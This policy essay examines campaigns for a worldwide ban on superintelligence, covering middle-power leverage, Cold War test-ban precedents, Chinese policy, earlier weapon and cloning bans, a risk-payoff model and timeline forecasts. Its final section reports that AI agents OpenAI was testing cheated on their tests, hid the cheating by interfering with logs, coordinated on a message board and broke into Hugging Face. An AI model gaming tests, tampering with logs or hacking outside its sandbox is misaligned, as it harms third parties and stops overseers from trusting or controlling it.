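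Governments could also refuse to host frontier data centres. This is easier than stopping chip exports, and it would make companies build elsewhere or wait for electricity. But the largest American companies keep most of their computing power in the United States. Governments elsewhere usually compete for data centres, and the United Arab Emirates has staked much of its economic future on them.

Most countries' leverage is access to their markets. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to exclude from its market companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. The European Union, with about 450 million people, could cost American AI companies a lot of revenue this way. But European businesses would lose tools that their foreign competitors used, and those losses would grow as the tools improved. An AI company might also decide that the American market and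 its own use of superintelligence were worth more than European sales.

Governments have given way in much smaller conflicts with American technology companies. In June 2025 Canada was about to collect a digital services tax, which would have fallen largely on American firms. Trump broke off trade talks, and Canada cancelled the tax two days later. A coalition might hold out longer than Canada did, but Trump could offer each member a separate deal. To keep members from accepting, Amadori and colleagues propose heavy penalties for leaving. Those penalties would help only if governments agreed to them before the pressure began, and they might make governments less willing to join.

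China can retaliate as well. When the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, in the autumn of 2025, China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories. The chips were simple and cheap, but European carmakers soon ran short of them. The Dutch government suspended its order within about seven weeks.

Supply pressure can also work on the United States. During its trade dispute with Washington in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. That November, as part of a truce, the United States suspended for a year a new export rule aimed at Chinese companies. This is the best recent evidence that a country controlling an essential supply can change American policy. But China doesn't depend on American protection, and it wanted relief from trade measures, which a president can grant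 and later take back. A coalition against superintelligence would ask the president to give up a technology he wants to lead in.

Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands are closer to Sweden's position in 2017, when an American warning about defence cooperation helped keep Sweden out of the nuclear ban treaty. They would have even more to lose than Sweden did.

### Browne's case for starting in Britain

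Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who has worked for years on nuclear disarmament, argues for going ahead anyway in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. He wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states to ban it everywhere. He thinks Britain is well placed to lead because it held the first AI safety summit in 2023 and founded the first state institute for testing AI. That institute relies on companies' voluntary cooperation, so he thinks it can't protect the country by itself.

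Browne considers superintelligence harder to contain than nuclear weapons, because a bomb cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being switched off. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, scientists calculated whether it might ignite the atmosphere and found this extraordinarily unlikely. Browne says that many leading AI scientists today, by contrast, warn that they know of no way to control AI more intelligent than people. He argues that no state has an interest in anyone building something that nobody can control, so all governments should in principle be able to agree on a ban.

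That argument is sound if governments accept its premise, but the two that matter most, the United States and China, have not. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would keep its lead in AI "safely and responsibly". An American president who believes that superintelligence is controllable will see it as a powerful weapon and a source of wealth, and will worry mainly about China getting it first. Browne's coalition would have to change that belief as well as apply pressure.

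His first step would have more effect than most national bans because Britain has Google DeepMind. A country where nobody could build superintelligence gives up almost nothing by banning it, and the US government would learn little from such a law. A ban that DeepMind had to obey would stop some real work and give other governments a tested legal definition. But Google might move the work to California, leaving Britain with less influence over it. France faces the same risk with its own developer, Mistral. The British government has already rejected the Sobel bill, so no government yet supports Browne's plan.

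States that never had a developer needn't lose influence by banning superintelligence at home. ASML's machines, for example, would be as valuable under a Dutch ban as without one. The Netherlands would use the influence they give it only if the ban also restricted exports, and doing so might exhaust that influence. Scher and colleagues expect that states with "specific leverage over AI development" might join the American-Chinese council in their draft treaty. On that view, the Dutch would get a seat because of ASML, whether or not their parliament had passed a ban.

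### Critics of middle-power strategies

Some analysts want middle powers to use the same leverage for the opposite purpose. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, thinks American companies are the most likely to build superintelligence. It advises Britain, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to help the United States win the race in return for guaranteed access to frontier AI. They could host secure data centres, invest in the leading companies and support American foreign policy. Forethought says they should be ready to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead if the United States still refuses them access.

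This strategy requires much less of the United States than a ban does. A president could give allies access to AI and still build it, and American companies would gain customers. Forethought advises middle powers to demand a pause if they see the United States heading for total dominance. But it warns that the United States may refuse, since it would give up a lot by pausing if the risk of losing control is low. Forethought also sees a pause as only a temporary measure.

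The plan's weakness is its threat to supply China. The threat would only work if allies were prepared to carry it out, and doing so would speed up China's progress toward superintelligence. Anyone who agrees with Browne about the danger would regard that as worse than losing access. Forethought's final safeguard is also hard to believe in. Forethought wants the United States to build a superintelligence that refuses to help attack middle powers, but admits that this would be unpopular and very difficult to verify.

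In *The Awareness Gap*, Anton Leicht argues that middle powers don't understand how fast AI is advancing and are mishandling their positions as a result. He worries that they could become dependent on America's adversaries or have reasons to obstruct AI progress worldwide. He would probably see a coalition against superintelligence as an example of the problem. His argument should also worry the coalition's supporters, because a government that underestimates AI is unlikely to accept an embargo, broken alliances and higher prices to stop it.

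Chatham House recommends a slower course, in which a country becomes indispensable in one part of the AI supply chain, as the Netherlands already is through ASML, which makes chipmaking machines. Such a country would have more influence over a future agreement, but it would also earn more from the AI boom and have companies and workers who wanted the boom to continue. ASML's best customers, for example, make chips for the companies that a ban would stop from building superintelligence.

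Countries in the supply chain could help without confronting anyone by investing in hardware that can verify a future agreement between the United States and China, as Brakel wants governments to do. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan are well placed to do this because their companies know who buys the machines, chips and memory and could help build monitoring into them. The United States and China would still have to agree to use the hardware.

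## Can campaigns in democracies influence China?

Opponents of a ban often argue that campaigns for one can restrain only democracies. Pledges get much of their force from officials who fear losing votes, and China's leaders don't face competitive elections. If campaigners succeed in the United States but fail in China, American companies will stop, and Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company will catch up in about six months. On this view, campaigners might only change which country builds superintelligence first.

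The argument is strongest against demands that one country stop alone, like the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill. It is weaker against Bloomington's resolution, which also seeks international agreements, and against a demand like the nuclear freeze, which applied to both superpowers. A mutual halt wouldn't hand the lead to China, but campaigners would still need some way to win over a government that doesn't answer to voters. Western scientists and peace groups faced the same problem with the Soviet Union.

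### Doctors and physicists in Moscow

During the Cold War, scientists from both sides met at the Pugwash conferences on weapons, which began in 1957, and doctors met through International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, founded in 1980. In *Unarmed Forces*, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista used Russian archives and interviews to trace how such groups affected Soviet policy on nuclear testing, missile defence and conventional forces. He concludes that these groups were at times crucial in encouraging moderate policies over hard-line ones, because they gave the leaders of a closed society information and ideas.

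These groups relied more on access to leaders than on numbers. Yevgeny Chazov, the Soviet co-founder of the physicians' group, was a cardiologist who treated the country's leaders. Mikhail Gorbachev visited Britain in December 1984, three months before he took power. The physicist Yevgeny Velikhov accompanied him and became a close adviser, according to Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*.

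Gorbachev's first initiative on nuclear arms control was to stop underground tests from 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, without waiting for the United States to do the same. The halt was supposed to end that December, but he extended it through 1986.

Legislators had some part in this. Parliamentarians for Global Action, one of the groups whose influence Evangelista assesses, helped bring together the leaders of six countries, including India, Mexico and Sweden, to call for an end to nuclear testing. In March 1986 Gorbachev answered one of the leaders' appeals by promising not to test before the next American test. The United States tested again that month, but he later extended the Soviet halt. Soviet tests resumed in February 1987.

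The objection predicts almost the opposite of what happened during the moratorium. The Soviet Union, which had no competitive elections, stopped testing, while the United States, a democracy, carried out more than twenty tests and did not join the halt. Physics Today notes that Nikita Khrushchev had more success with a similar moratorium in 1958, which President Eisenhower joined five months later and which helped lead to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Eisenhower was already interested in a test ban, whereas Reagan wanted tests for new weapons.

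The scientists' share of the credit is harder to establish. Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, a set of interview notes, records that Soviet archives held less on the subject than one might hope, so the case relies more on interviews. American officials dismissed the moratorium as propaganda, and Gorbachev certainly wanted to impress Western opinion. Other observers think the activists had negligible influence and credit the Reagan administration alone with ending the Cold War, but that doesn't explain the moratorium well, because Reagan's government didn't want one.

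Much depended on Gorbachev. By 1985, Chazov had known earlier leaders and Pugwash had been meeting for almost three decades. These contacts may already have had some effect. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected limits on missile defences, but his government accepted them in a treaty five years later, after American scientists had argued for them at Pugwash and elsewhere. Stopping tests while the United States continued was a much bigger step, and no other Soviet leader after Khrushchev took it. Because Soviet power was so centralised, advisers who persuaded the general secretary didn't also have to persuade a legislature, but they had no one else to appeal to if he wasn't interested.

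### A protest that helped close a test site

The Soviet Union carried out 456 nuclear tests at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan over forty years, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2011). In February 1989, after radioactive gas leaked from underground tests, the poet Olzhas Suleimenov used a television appearance to call a public meeting. The movement that followed took the name Nevada–Semipalatinsk in solidarity with protesters at the American test site. Meduza's *Long live the test ban* (2024) calls it the largest peace movement in the Soviet Union and reports that 50,000 people gathered on the steppe late that summer. Bowdoin College's *Nevada Semipalatinsk* (2023) reports that demonstrations supporting its demands spread to the United States, Japan and West Germany.

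Suleimenov took the demand to the new Soviet parliament, where he had a seat. The last explosion at Semipalatinsk was in October 1989. On 20 November, the Supreme Soviet resolved to close the site, and Kazakhstan's own legislature did the same in May 1990, according to Vlast's *Kazakhstan marks 36 years since the last nuclear test at the Polygon*. The site closed on 29 August 1991. Kamila Smagulova, who studies the movement, told Vlast that the activists' contributions are "seriously underestimated" because official accounts credit Nursultan Nazarbayev, then Kazakhstan's leader.

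This case nearly passes the test for influence. The armed forces valued the site, and legislators voted to close it within a year of the first protest. But the site finally closed days after a failed coup in Moscow had badly weakened the central government, so protest alone can't explain the closure. And although the movement had already stopped testing in Kazakhstan, the Soviet Union carried out another nuclear test at its Arctic site in October 1990.

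It also needed the freedoms Gorbachev had introduced, especially partly competitive elections and looser censorship. In 1982, under Brezhnev, the authorities had confined a founder of an independent peace group in Moscow to a psychiatric hospital.

### Who could sign a pledge in China?

A campaigner like Suleimenov would have no similar opening in China today. The National People's Congress has nearly 3,000 deputies and usually meets for about a week each March. The full congress has never rejected a bill. Deputies can submit suggestions, and some have done so on AI, but the Communist Party controls who gets a seat. A deputy who publicly demanded an end to work the leadership supports would be taking a serious risk. If many deputies signed a pledge against superintelligence, it would almost certainly be because the leadership had already approved it.

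ControlAI couldn't repeat its British method in China either. Since 2017, foreign non-profits there have had to register with the police and find an official Chinese sponsor.

Chinese scientists have more freedom to speak out. Since 2023 they have met Western researchers in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which resemble the Pugwash conferences. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked governments to set red lines that others could verify. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who teaches at Tsinghua University, took part in the dialogues and signed the 2025 statement on superintelligence. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu, also signed it. The demand for a prohibition therefore has respected supporters in China, even if no legislator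 there has made it.

Some Chinese scientists can reach the country's top leaders. President Xi Jinping wrote to Yao in 2024, and the computer scientist Zheng Nanning lectured the party's Politburo on AI in April 2025. But there is no public evidence that either of them urged Xi to stop developing superintelligence, or that he would have listened. A Chinese scientist may be influencing Xi privately, as Velikhov influenced Gorbachev, without foreigners knowing it.

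### Human control and faster development

Chinese leaders speak readily about keeping AI under control. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi asked how people would "get along with thinking machines" and called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to ensure that AI is "always under human control" (Xi, 2026). He also wanted governments to agree soon on a "consensus-based global governance framework", with an important role for the United Nations.

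None of the four recommendations in Xi's speech would limit how capable AI may become. The first was to speed up innovation. Elsewhere in the speech, Xi opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, probably a reference to American export controls. A framework based on consensus would also give China a veto.

Chinese technical documents discuss loss of control more directly. An official AI safety framework from September 2024 listed the possibility of AI one day acquiring resources, copying itself and trying to take power from humans. A revision a year later added preventing loss of control to the framework's principles. The framework guides companies and regulators but doesn't forbid anyone to build more capable systems.

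Meanwhile the government wants far more AI. China's core AI industries were worth over 1.2 trillion yuan (about $177 billion) in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026). State funding is much smaller and hard to total, but one national AI fund, set up in January 2025, has about 60 billion yuan. Under its "AI Plus" plan, the government aims to spread AI agents and devices through most of the economy by 2030. At the Asia-Pacific summit in November 2026, Xi called the digital economy and AI "the engines of innovation-driven growth", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026).

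These plans are mostly about putting AI to use. If that is what Beijing mainly wants, an American pause would be less dangerous than the objection assumes, because China might take longer to build superintelligence than if it were racing to do so. But Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that human-level AI was only a starting point and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud computing over three years. DeepSeek's founder also wants to build human-level AI. The Chinese government has not publicly told either company to change course.

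### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

China announced a dialogue on AI with the United States after Trump visited Beijing in May. The US government did not at first issue a similar statement, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* by CSIS, an American research institute. The two governments then discussed AI during trade talks in September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) describes this as the first AI dialogue within that trade mechanism. Officials from the two countries had already met about AI in Geneva in 2024, under President Biden.

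During Xi's visit to Washington later in September, the governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese version refers only to AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general, so the dialogue's name doesn't mean the two countries are negotiating over superintelligence as campaigners define it.

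The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that the US and China expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A channel for reporting incidents could help if a system escaped from one country's laboratory and attacked the other's networks. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, a week after Bessent's speech, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

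Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). If his account is right, the agreement goes beyond a 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. China's official account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), doesn't mention this agreement. It reports that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate on AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, and that Trump wanted more cooperation on super intelligence, energy and farm products.

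On the day of the meeting, Trump also told Asia-Pacific leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Days earlier, his government had issued a rule to make it harder for Chinese companies to rent American-designed chips in data centres abroad. The 2026 talks produced a way to report accidents and perhaps a limit on military use, while both countries continued to compete. It is unclear whether the separate round of AI talks due in November took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

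### Persuading Beijing or Washington

Foreign pledges might persuade Chinese leaders directly, or they might make an American president willing to offer China a deal. Campaigners sometimes combine these claims, but the evidence for each is different.

There is little sign that campaigns in democracies have directly persuaded China. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 already said that AI should always remain under human control. ControlAI didn't begin approaching British politicians until more than a year later, so its pledges can't have produced that language. Similarly, China began limiting its landmine exports before the mine ban treaty, which is another reason to be careful about crediting campaigns for what Beijing already intended to do.

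Pledges in democracies could even make China less willing to accept a ban. Before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators argued that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). Officials who believed this might take Western calls for a ban as a reason to keep developing AI. A joint appeal by Chinese and Western scientists would be harder to dismiss as a sign of American weakness.

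Better evidence for direct influence would be a Chinese policy paper that cited foreign pledges as a reason for a limit, or a Chinese company that dropped superintelligence as a goal after officials intervened. Such a paper may exist, but the party rarely publishes its internal discussions. Historians could test Evangelista's argument only because some Soviet archives opened and former officials were willing to talk.

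Campaigns could more plausibly influence China through Washington. Pressure from the nuclear freeze movement led Reagan to start arms talks earlier than he had intended, and American campaigners can still use elections to press a president. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that the September agreement followed weeks of growing calls for stricter regulation from prominent people in technology and politics. Those calls may have made an agreement more attractive to Trump, but they didn't start the talks, since China had announced a dialogue in May and Reuters was reporting plans for one by July. White House records from before the summit that discuss domestic pressure would strengthen the case, but none are public.

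Campaigners would also need Beijing to accept whatever Washington offered. China has accepted at least one limit that left it behind the United States. In September 1996 it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty after 45 nuclear tests, compared with more than a thousand by the United States. China had stopped testing only that July, four years after the United States. Neither country has ratified the treaty, and American officials have accused China of secret small tests, which it denies. Still, China gave up large tests once the United States had done so and China had finished its own series.

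A similar offer on AI would be harder to design. A limit on training would remove some of the American advantage in computing power. But if the United States kept its larger stock of chips, Chinese leaders might fear that it would cheat or leave the agreement and race ahead. They might ask for an end to export controls in return, which would give China more of the chips it would need to break the agreement. China would also have to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

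The most useful missing evidence is how China would respond to a specific proposal for a mutual halt with inspections. No American president has made such a proposal, so Xi has been able to call for human control of AI without deciding how much Chinese development he would give up for it.

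## How closely does a superintelligence ban resemble the earlier bans?

Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence most often cite the treaties on landmines and nuclear weapons, which dealt with weapons that armies already owned. Two other bans came earlier in a technology's development. In 1995 governments banned blinding laser weapons before any army had widely deployed them. Dozens of countries have outlawed reproductive cloning, which means creating a baby genetically identical to another person, although no case has been confirmed. The table compares these technologies with superintelligence, as each stood when governments were deciding on a ban.

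| | Antipersonnel mines | Cluster munitions | Nuclear weapons | Blinding lasers | Reproductive cloning | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it exist? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Prototypes, one on sale | Only in animals | No |
| Builders | Over 50 countries | Over 30 countries | Nine countries | A few, including the US and China | Any of a few skilled laboratories | A handful of companies, mostly American |
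| Military value | Modest | Moderate | Very high | Modest | None | Possibly decisive |
| Commercial value | Low | Low | Moderate, for contractors | Low | Low | Enormous |
| Visible victims | Many | Many | Survivors of bombs and tests | None | None | None |
| Definition | Fairly easy | Hard | Easy | Fairly easy | Easy | Very hard |
| Verification | Hard, but seldom vital | Hard, but seldom vital | Possible with intrusive inspections | Hard, so negotiators left it out | Hard | Feasible for large chip clusters, hard for research |
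| Does one violator defeat the purpose? | No | No | Largely | No | No | Yes |

A ban on superintelligence would be easier than the mine ban in one respect, because it would have to restrain far fewer organisations, most of them in one country.

The most important difference is that a single violator would undermine a superintelligence ban more than it would the earlier bans. A country that clears its mines makes its own fields safer even while Russia lays new ones in Ukraine, but a country that gives up superintelligence is still in danger if anyone else builds it. Its restraint might delay the disaster, since fewer developers would probably make slower progress, but the ban's supporters want more than a delay.

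How much verification a ban needs depends on how much a member can gain by cheating and how much that endangers the others. Members of the mine ban mostly report on themselves, which works tolerably well because a cheat gains little and endangers few other members. A superintelligence treaty with the same rules would depend on every developer being honest.

The other serious difference is how valuable superintelligence would be. Ban treaties have led some countries to give up mines and cluster munitions, but none to give up nuclear weapons. Governments that expect superintelligence to bring military dominance will probably treat it like a nuclear weapon. Unlike a nuclear weapon, it would also make its owner a great deal of money, and the systems leading up to it already do.

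Visible victims seem to matter less in winning a ban than the landmine campaign suggests. Blinding lasers had no visible victims, so the Red Cross illustrated its brochure with soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, and the lasers were still banned.

### Why governments banned blinding lasers

In 1986, Sweden and Switzerland proposed outlawing laser weapons against people. Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, recalls that most governments ignored the idea because they thought such weapons were science fiction. She worked for the International Committee of the Red Cross, which led the campaign for a ban.

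In spring 1995, the Chinese company Norinco offered a portable laser at an arms fair, with a leaflet advertising its ability to injure an enemy's eyes. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away. These products ended much of the indifference, because governments could see that the weapons would soon spread.

The talks took place in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a forum that works by consensus and has since failed to ban autonomous weapons. In January 1995 the United States was the only country at a preparatory meeting to oppose any new rule on lasers, and it could have blocked one. Senator Patrick Leahy and two congressmen had begun writing to President Clinton and his ministers in favour of a ban. In May a Human Rights Watch report helped prompt a high-level Pentagon study, and on 31 July 51 senators and representatives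 wrote to the defense secretary.

On 31 August the United States approved a contract for fifty prototypes of the rifle-mounted laser, according to Human Rights Watch (1995). The next day the Pentagon renounced lasers designed to blind people permanently and said it supported negotiations. On 5 October it ordered the army to stop the programme, and the conference adopted the ban eight days later. Arkin (1995), in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, called this a "stunning reversal" of a 22-year-old policy.

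This case passes most of the test for influence. The United States had opposed the ban and was buying the weapon, but it changed course a month after the legislators' letter. Doswald-Beck took part and had an interest in the outcome, but the dates support her account. The letter may be the best precedent for a legislators' pledge, although its signatories sat in Congress, which funds the Pentagon.

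The ban also required countries to give up little. The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) covers only lasers designed to blind, whether as their sole purpose or "as one of their combat functions". Armies kept the lasers they use to measure distances and guide bombs, and Stop Killer Robots (2014) says this limit let many major military powers accept the ban. Ten countries wanted to forbid production too, but four objected that this would require verification, so the protocol forbids only use and transfer. A superintelligence ban that allowed production would be almost useless, because a system could escape from its developer before anyone chose to use it.

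Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* adds that blinding lasers would have cost no more than a rifle. Experts expected rich countries to keep their lead for 20 or 30 years at most, which helped convince armies that they would be better off if nobody had the weapon. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that autonomous weapons might transform war in a way these lasers would not have, and argues that this makes a ban on autonomous weapons more urgent. Their potential to transform war does make a ban more urgent, but it also makes governments less willing to agree to one.

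The conference that banned blinding lasers failed to agree on landmines, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Armies had millions of mines but only prototypes of the lasers. A ban may therefore be easier to get before a weapon is in service, which supports acting on superintelligence now. But AI companies have already invested far more in reaching superintelligence than anyone had invested in blinding lasers.

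### Why cloning bans have held

Scottish scientists announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Less than a year later, European governments opened a treaty against human cloning for signature. They could act quickly because hardly anyone wanted cloned children and no country expected cloning to give it power over its neighbours. The method was also plainly dangerous, since the scientists had needed 277 attempts to produce one lamb, and most researchers opposed trying it on people.

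Governments have not agreed on a worldwide treaty against reproductive cloning. France and Germany proposed one in 2001, but the United States and others also wanted to ban cloning embryos for medical research. In 2005 the UN General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. The United States still has no federal ban on reproductive cloning.

So an agreement to ban something nearly everyone opposed failed when some governments tied it to restrictions on research that others valued. Campaigners against superintelligence would find it hard to avoid the same problem. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts ordinary AI research because that research could lead to superintelligence, whereas embryo research can't produce a cloned baby by accident.

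Bans on human cloning have held even though the method has improved. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018 with a version of the technique used for Dolly. A rogue clinic might still clone a person, which could be terrible for the child but would not endanger the rest of the world.

### When does building superintelligence pay?

A simple calculation shows why the effect of one violator matters so much. Suppose a developer gains 10 if it builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it, and everyone, including the developer, loses 100 if it does not. The numbers are only illustrative. If p is the chance of losing control, building alone is worth on average

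10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p.

The developer's expected payoff from building is positive only if the risk p is below 1 in 11, or about 9%. At a risk of 20%, the developer can expect to lose 12 by building and lose nothing by abstaining. A country without a developer gains nothing in either case and still stands to lose 100, so any risk is too high for it. This is one reason signatures are easier to collect in countries that could not build superintelligence.

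Now suppose a rival will build anyway, also with a 20% risk of losing control. A developer that abstains still loses 100 if the rival loses control, for an average loss of 20. If both build and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses control is 36%, and the developer's average result is 0.64 × 10 − 0.36 × 100 = −29.6. Abstaining is still better, but by 9.6 instead of 12. It reduces the risk by 16 percentage points rather than 20, because sometimes the rival would have caused the disaster anyway.

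Abstaining prevents even less harm if the risks aren't independent. Two companies that use similar methods may fail for the same reason. In the extreme case, where both keep control or both lose it, the developer prevents nothing by abstaining and gives up an average gain of 8.

Falling behind may also harm the developer. Suppose it loses 30 if it abstains and the rival keeps control, because the rival then dominates the developer's market or country. With independent risks of 20%, the developer's average results are as follows.

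| | Rival stops | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Developer stops | 0 | −44 |
| Developer builds | −12 | −29.6 |

The developer should now build if it thinks the rival is more than about 45% likely to build, and stop otherwise. Both would be much better off if both stopped, but each may build for fear that the other will. A race would probably also raise the risk by leaving less time for safety work.

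The obstacle a campaign must overcome therefore depends on the developer's estimate of the risk. With these numbers, a developer that puts the risk below 9% will build even if it is guaranteed that rivals such as China will stop, so campaigners must first convince it of the danger. One that puts the risk between 9% and 36% will stop only if it is confident enough that its rivals will stop too, so inspections and enforcement would do more to persuade it than further warnings. One that puts the risk above 36% will stop whatever its rivals do.

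American politicians hold several of these positions. President Trump seems to think the risk is low. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Senator Joni Ernst was more concerned about China: "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Senator Gary Peters thought policymakers were caught "between a rock and a hard place" for the same reason. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego doubted China would let rogue AI agents run free when it controls its internet so tightly. If Gallego is right, confidence in China may be easier to establish than his colleagues assume, though a government can control AI tightly and still race to improve it.

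When there are several developers, the most optimistic one matters most. Suppose four companies put the risk at 5%, 15%, 25% and 40%, and each trusts the others to stop. Only the company that puts it at 5% will build, but that is enough to endanger everyone, so persuading most of the industry would not solve the problem.

Campaigners could also argue that the gain from building superintelligence is smaller than it looks, as the experts did with lasers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects that China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher if an American company built one soon. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, add that China might get the model itself. If theft halved the gain from building, the highest acceptable risk for a lone developer would fall from 9% to just under 5%. This argument might appeal to officials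 who don't believe AI could escape human control.

### Which would come first?

The three ban treaties give a rough idea of how long a campaign takes. ControlAI began approaching British politicians in December 2024, a reasonable start date for the campaign against superintelligence.

| Campaign | Began | Signature | In force | Equivalent dates for superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | October 1992 | December 1997 | March 1999 | Signature February 2030, in force May 2031 |
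| Cluster munitions | November 2003 | December 2008 | August 2010 | Signature January 2030, in force September 2031 |
| Nuclear weapons | April 2007 | September 2017 | January 2021 | Signature May 2035, in force September 2038 |

Every date would be 21 months earlier if we counted from March 2023, when an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause on the most powerful AI. But all three treaties went ahead without the major powers, so a treaty that included the United States and China might well take longer.

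Lifland and colleagues forecast in November 2026 that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a level of ability close to most definitions of superintelligence. If they are right, a treaty that moved as fast as the landmine ban would open for signature about two years too late.

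Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues therefore calculated that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model. They published quickly and warned of possible errors.

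The group has revised its forecasts often. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) pushed back its forecast for the full automation of coding by about three to five years. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had since moved his own forecast for that milestone earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress in 2025 was about 65% of the pace in their best-known scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. Forecasts that move by years within twelve months are weak evidence for any particular date, but they are a good reason not to rely on having until 2030.

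Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He warns against any plan that needs more time than that or that fails if events take longer. He reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. A treaty that took as long as the landmine treaty would be ready to sign at about the same time.

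In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will determine how fast society changes. They give no date for superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

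Only part of this argument suggests there is more time to agree on a ban. Hospitals and courts may take decades to adopt AI, but a ban on building superintelligence must come before someone builds it. The finding about open-ended research is more relevant, since AI that can't do such research will take longer to improve itself. That finding is compatible with METR's estimate, because agents can speed up a laboratory's work considerably without being able to write a good paper alone. Kapoor and colleagues would use the extra time to make society more resilient, not to pursue a ban. They think that critics who concentrate on slowing AI overlook the same bottlenecks as the industry's leaders do.

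Once governments are willing, they can adopt a treaty in less time than these campaigns took. Sweden submitted its written proposal on blinding lasers in August 1994, and states adopted the ban fourteen months later. At the same pace, a process starting in December 2026 would produce a treaty text in February 2028. The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Lifland and colleagues therefore recommend an industry-wide pause first, followed by an international agreement.

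### Did the 2026 break-ins change the politics?

A shock might shorten the timetable, and one came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Chris Painter, METR's president, told the Senate hearing that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. About 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs.

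The first official response was mild, with the White House monitoring the incident as of 23 July (Revell, 2026, *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*). Pressure grew in September, when senators from both parties sent OpenAI separate demands for information (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*). One of them, the Republican Josh Hawley, called decisions by OpenAI's leaders "reckless" and cited warnings that AI could threaten humanity's existence (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

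Hawley's hearing focused on liability, and he proposed that "if you break it, you pay for it." Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested holding companies responsible for serious damage caused by their agents, even without proof of intent. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, said "these are our warning shots" and wanted independent testing throughout a model's development.

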